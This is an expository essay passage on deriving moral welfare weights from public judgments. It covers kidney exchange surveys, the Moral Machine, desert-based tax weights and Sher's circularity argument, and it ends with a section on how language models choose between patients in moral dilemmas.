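In Rebecca Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex* (2014), a Google programmer tells a resurrected Plato that a version of PageRank could settle what justice is. Plato gets him to see that choosing between versions would involve moral choices. Aaronson agrees, and says that choosing between his own scores, eigenjesus and eigenmoses, is also a moral judgment. But he doesn't think this makes the scores useless. Google's engineers also need some idea of what makes a page important before they can design a ranking, and people still use the ranking every day.

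Google can find out whether searchers are satisfied with its results, but the hospital has no comparable test. If eigenmoses gives Ann 0.37 and the grudger 0.60, the hospital can check those scores only by asking people whether a woman who helps everyone is really worse than one who never forgives. A formula that agreed with people about clear cases could still save the work of judging thousands of others. But the hospital would have to collect people's judgments first, and it might do better to take the weights directly from them.

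## Taking the weights from people's judgments

A hospital could ask people which patients should get the medicine, instead of calculating a score from each patient's record. Researchers have asked the public similar questions about kidneys, self-driving cars and taxes, and some have turned the answers into welfare weights.

### Choosing between kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Suppose Cara has blood type A and her donor has type B, while Ann and Ben both have type B and their donors have type A. Cara's pair can swap with Ann's or with Ben's. Either way, two people get a kidney and one goes without. Both swaps score the same under an algorithm that maximises the number of transplants, so its choice between Ann and Ben may depend on details of the software.

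Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break such ties. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age got 80 mentions as something to consider, although the researchers had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, got 53, and general health got 44. Nine people said that a criminal record should count, and four said that it should not. The researchers kept only the three most popular categories, which excluded criminal record. They point out that many more people, perhaps 30, might have said it should count if asked directly.

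Next, 289 other people each chose between eight imaginary patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

| Patient | How often people chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no other illness | 94% | 1 |
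| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no other illness | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no other illness | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no other illness | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.0028 |

People held heavy drinking against a patient more than they did past cancer. They may have blamed drinkers for their illness, which is a judgment about desert, or they may have expected drinkers to damage the new kidney, which would reduce the good the transplant does. A welfare-only objective already counts that second reason. We can't tell from the survey which reason people had.

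### From votes to weights

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each choice as a contest between two players. It finds the scores p that best fit the rule:

Chance that someone picks i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

For the top two patients in the table, this gives 1 / 1.236, so the predicted share of people who pick the first is about 81%. Only the ratios between scores matter, and the researchers set the highest to 1.

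These ratios measure how widely people agree, not how much more they think one patient matters. If 90 people out of 100 choose Ann over Ben, her score is nine times his, even if all 90 think her claim is only slightly stronger. If all 100 choose her, no finite ratio is large enough to match their choices. Using the scores as welfare weights would give absurd results. One transplant for the first patient in the table would count for more than four transplants for patients like the second (4 × 0.236 = 0.94), and for more than 350 for patients like the last.

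Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by never letting the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number, then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that reach it. Such ties are much more common than they would be if the exchange also measured how much each patient gains.

The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. It treated all eight kinds of patient alike until the scores were added, and then it matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

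The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, which kept the patients in the same order. This is reassuring if the scores are only used to break ties, but it means that the simulations give no evidence that the sizes of the scores are right. A hospital would need accurate sizes to weigh a benefit of 10 for Ann against 12 for Ben. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange.

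In an interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants would count a criminal record, mainly for serious violent crimes. Others said that a record was medically irrelevant, or that counting it could make existing biases worse. Two participants expressed both views. Almost everyone volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not matter.

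### Criminals in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to Catholic News Agency's *When self driving cars are forced to crash whom should they hit*, it collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most wanted to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl and a boy. Criminals ranked below dogs. Only cats ranked lower, judging by the chart that PowerNation's *Study Shows People Would Rather Autonomous Cars Kill Criminals Over Dogs* describes.

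The data don't establish that the public gives bad people a very low weight, though they seem to point that way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) focused on nine factors, such as age and social status, and included criminals as extra characters not linked to any of them. A visitor who saw a criminal didn't know what the person had done, or whether they had served a sentence or reformed. Visitors might have thought that criminals deserve less, or that a criminal who survived would hurt someone else. The comparison with dogs is even harder to interpret, because a dog has no virtue to reward and some people love dogs.

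One of the nine factors, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, comes closer to desert. People preferred to spare legal crossers over jaywalkers. A jaywalker helps to cause the danger, as Boris does in Kagan's example of the factory explosion. But this is evidence about responsibility for a particular accident rather than about character, since a kind person can cross at a red light.

The format of the questions also affects the answers. Each dilemma, like the trolley problem, makes the visitor choose who will die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally, and they support this with several studies that used a different format. If they are right, many visitors may have ranked criminals last only because they had to rank somebody last.

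The researchers behind the website don't propose to turn its rankings into rules. Edmond Awad, who led the work, told Valley News that policymakers don't have to cater to the public's preferences but should know them, so that they can anticipate how people will react to an accident. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall calls putting dogs before criminals unethical.

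### Weights for taxpayers

Economists have gone further in using perceived desert to set weights. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) give each person a weight equal to the value society puts on that person having one more dollar. A small tax reform is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on anything people think is relevant to fairness, including how much tax someone has paid or what they would have done without government benefits.

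In one of their examples, people who can't work have the usual weight for someone poor, while "free loaders", who would work if benefits were less generous, have a weight of 0. Suppose a reform takes $1 from each of ten taxpayers, who have a weight of 1, and gives $1 to each of ten people without jobs. If none of the ten can work and each has a weight of 2, the reform gains 20 and loses 10. If six of them are free loaders, it gains only 8 and still loses 10, so the government should reject it.

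In an online appendix, Saez and Stantcheva describe a survey of about 1,100 Americans from December 2012. Respondents ranked four people, each living on $15,000 a year in benefits, by how much they deserved another $1,000:

| Recipient | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled and unable to work | 1.4 | 57.5% | 2.3% |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 1.6 | 37.3% | 2.9% |
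| Unemployed and not looking | 3.0 | 2.7% | 25.0% |
| On welfare and not looking | 3.5 | 2.5% | 70.8% |

Other questions compared two people with equal incomes and taxes. When one worked 60 hours a week for $10 an hour and the other worked 20 hours for $30 an hour, 43% thought the first deserved a tax break more, 3% chose the second, and the rest saw no difference. When one loved spending money and the other was frugal, 74% saw no difference and 22% favoured the frugal one. Only 4% favoured the spender, whom a utilitarian would choose because the spender would presumably enjoy the extra money more.

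The survey is good evidence that many people don't judge tax policy by welfare alone. However, its questions were about work, thrift and taxes, not malice, and a malicious person can be hard-working and frugal.

### How the weights can go round in a circle

Sher (2021) shows in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that such weights can lead to contradictions. In a simplified version of the argument, people have a weight of 3 if they work full-time, 2 if they work part-time and 1 if they don't work. Under plan 1, the tax rules lead Ann to work full-time and Ben not to work. Under plan 2, they swap roles. Work brings each of them just enough extra money to make up for the effort, so each is equally well off under either plan. Cara works part-time and is unaffected, and the two plans raise the same revenue.

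Now consider taking $1 from Ann and giving it to Cara:

| | Ann's weight | Cara's weight | Value of moving $1 from Ann to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = +1 |

The transfer makes plan 1 worse and plan 2 better. But nobody gains or loses in moving between the two original plans, so they rank equally. The two plans with the transfer also rank equally, because Ann is $1 worse off and Cara $1 better off in both. Putting these together:

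Plan 1 is better than plan 1 with the transfer,

which is as good as plan 2 with the transfer,

which is better than plan 2,

which is as good as plan 1.

So plan 1 is better than itself. In Sher's own example, the weights depend on taxes paid instead of work. A series of small changes connects the two plans, and each change leaves everyone equally well off.

Sher proves that, under some simplifying assumptions about how people value income and effort, the weights avoid such circles only if each person's weight stays the same whenever that person is equally well off. Ann could still have a permanently higher weight than Ben because she is kind. But her weight can't rise when she works harder if she is just as well off as before, and many of the survey's respondents cared about that kind of conduct.

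Saez and Stantcheva had already conceded that their theory evaluates only small changes to an existing tax system, and that it can't rank local optima if there is more than one, though they expect there will usually be only one. A government could therefore use the weights to judge its next reform without trying to rank every possible policy. Sher replies that a government that finds a worthwhile reform will then have to consider other policies, and that circles can arise even among policies that differ very little. This is a serious problem for a government that makes many small reforms, because it could end up where it started even though it judged every step to be an improvement or no worse than staying put.

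Another defence is that people's views may be inconsistent, in which case weights that produce circular rankings describe them accurately. Sher agrees that many people may not have a consistent ranking of tax policies. The objection is that the method would misrepresent even people whose ranking is consistent, if it depends on more than welfare.

Sher mentions two ways to avoid the circles. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet would keep a single overall objective and let fairness guide how it measures each person's well-being. Sher doubts that this can capture merit or entitlement, and suggests subtracting a separate term for unfairness. For someone who thinks that taxation violates people's rights, the objective would be:

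V = α × total welfare − (1 − α) × total moral cost of taxing people

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much welfare matters. The formula can't rank policies in a circle, because it gives each policy a single number. But it may rank one policy above another that is better for everyone, as Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies. Sher accepts this as a drawback of taking values other than welfare seriously.

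### How language models choose

Researchers have started to ask language models similar questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited models' preferences between outcomes, calculated utilities from them, and found that the models had coherent systems of values. It also estimated exchange rates. If a model is indifferent between saving two people of one kind and saving one of another, its exchange rate between them is two to one. In principle, the same method could measure how many people like Ben a model would trade for one like Ann.

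*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that eight models gave the most similar answers when one option clearly saved more people or did less harm, and less similar answers when they had to compare different kinds of lives. In a lifeboat dilemma, models risked judging people by how useful their roles were. A useful person may still be malicious, like Ben the gifted surgeon.

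There is little direct evidence about character. The closest study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), compared how people and 19 versions of language models decided which of two patients should get a kidney, with the option of leaving it to chance. Only patient B had ever engaged in a harmful behaviour. People gave patient A the kidney in 67.6% of decisions, compared with 24.7% for models that answer directly and 9.4% for models that reason first. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

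The models distinguished clearly between levels of responsibility when the researchers asked them to rate it, so they hadn't overlooked it. The researchers also read the reasoning in cases where a model had rated a patient as highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of these cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. One would expect the same from an objective that satisfies anonymity, although the models gave a different reason. Choosing at random isn't obviously a mistake, since about 29% of the human participants did so too.

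In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had found nearly the opposite tendency a year earlier. The models they tested rarely expressed indecision, even when offered a coin flip, and their priorities differed sharply from people's. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't tell whether models have become more willing to leave such choices to chance. Dickerson and colleagues also found that training models on a few examples often brought their decisions closer to people's, so a developer could probably teach a model to favour patients whom the public considers blameless.

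These studies don't isolate malice. A better test would describe Ann and Ben as having the same illness and chance of recovery, with nobody else affected, and vary how much the dose would help Ben. If a model switched to Ben once the dose was worth 15 to him and 10 to Ann, its weight for her would be 1.5 times its weight for him. Asking people the same questions would show how much priority they give to kindness, instead of only how many of them give it any.

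### Desert or prejudice

Some popular judgments do seem to follow a principle. Respondents to Saez and Stantcheva's survey ranked people who can't find work well above people who aren't looking for it. But 71% put the welfare recipient last, and only 25% put the unemployed person who wasn't looking for work last, even though both received the same amount and preferred not to work. The unemployed person had at least lost a job, which may have made her seem more deserving, but the word "welfare" may also have made respondents less sympathetic to the other.

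The Moral Machine results show clearer signs of prejudice. The same visitors who ranked criminals low also preferred executives to homeless people and athletes to obese people. Homelessness isn't evidence of malice, so if people mark someone down for it, we can't assume that they mark criminals down only because of what criminals deserve.

The answers also depend on who is asked. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report differences between the public and experts, and between citizens of different countries, in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. In the tax survey, if taxes had no effect on how much people work, liberals' choices implied an ideal tax rate of 85% on extra income and conservatives' choices implied 57%.

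A designer can remove some prejudice by leaving features out. Freedman and colleagues didn't tell respondents the patients' race, so the scores couldn't depend on it directly. They warn that subtler forms of bias could remain. Suppose two groups of 100 people each include ten who have committed a violent assault, and the police catch all ten in the first group but only five in the second. A formula that doesn't use group membership gives everyone with a record a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1. The average weight is then 0.95 in the first group and 0.975 in the second, although the groups behaved in the same way.

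The designer needs a better reason than popularity for leaving a feature out. If the designer excludes race because most people object to using it, a more prejudiced public could put it back. A better reason is that race has nothing to do with what anyone deserves. But nobody deserves more for being 30 instead of 70 either, and age was the most popular feature in the kidney survey. To keep age, the designer would need another argument, such as that younger patients will benefit for longer or have lived fewer years.

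A designer also needs an argument for counting or ignoring criminal record. Freedman and colleagues left it out because few people mentioned it, but that is weak evidence about whether it should count. If a designer leaves it out because courts have already punished the offenders, or because policing is biased, the hospital may have to explain why it still penalises heavy drinkers, some of whom are addicts. If the designer includes it, someone has to decide which crimes count and for how long.

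Surveys can't settle these questions, because the designer has to answer them before deciding what to ask. Better measurement of welfare can't settle them either. Hammitt (2026), writing about cost-benefit analysis, argues that we have no objective way to compare different people's well-being, so someone has to choose the weights by judgment. Dworkin's objection to external preferences also applies here, since a survey about who should get a kidney collects only preferences about what other people get. If Ben's neighbours rank him last because they dislike his accent, their hostility lowers his weight as much as good evidence of his malice would.
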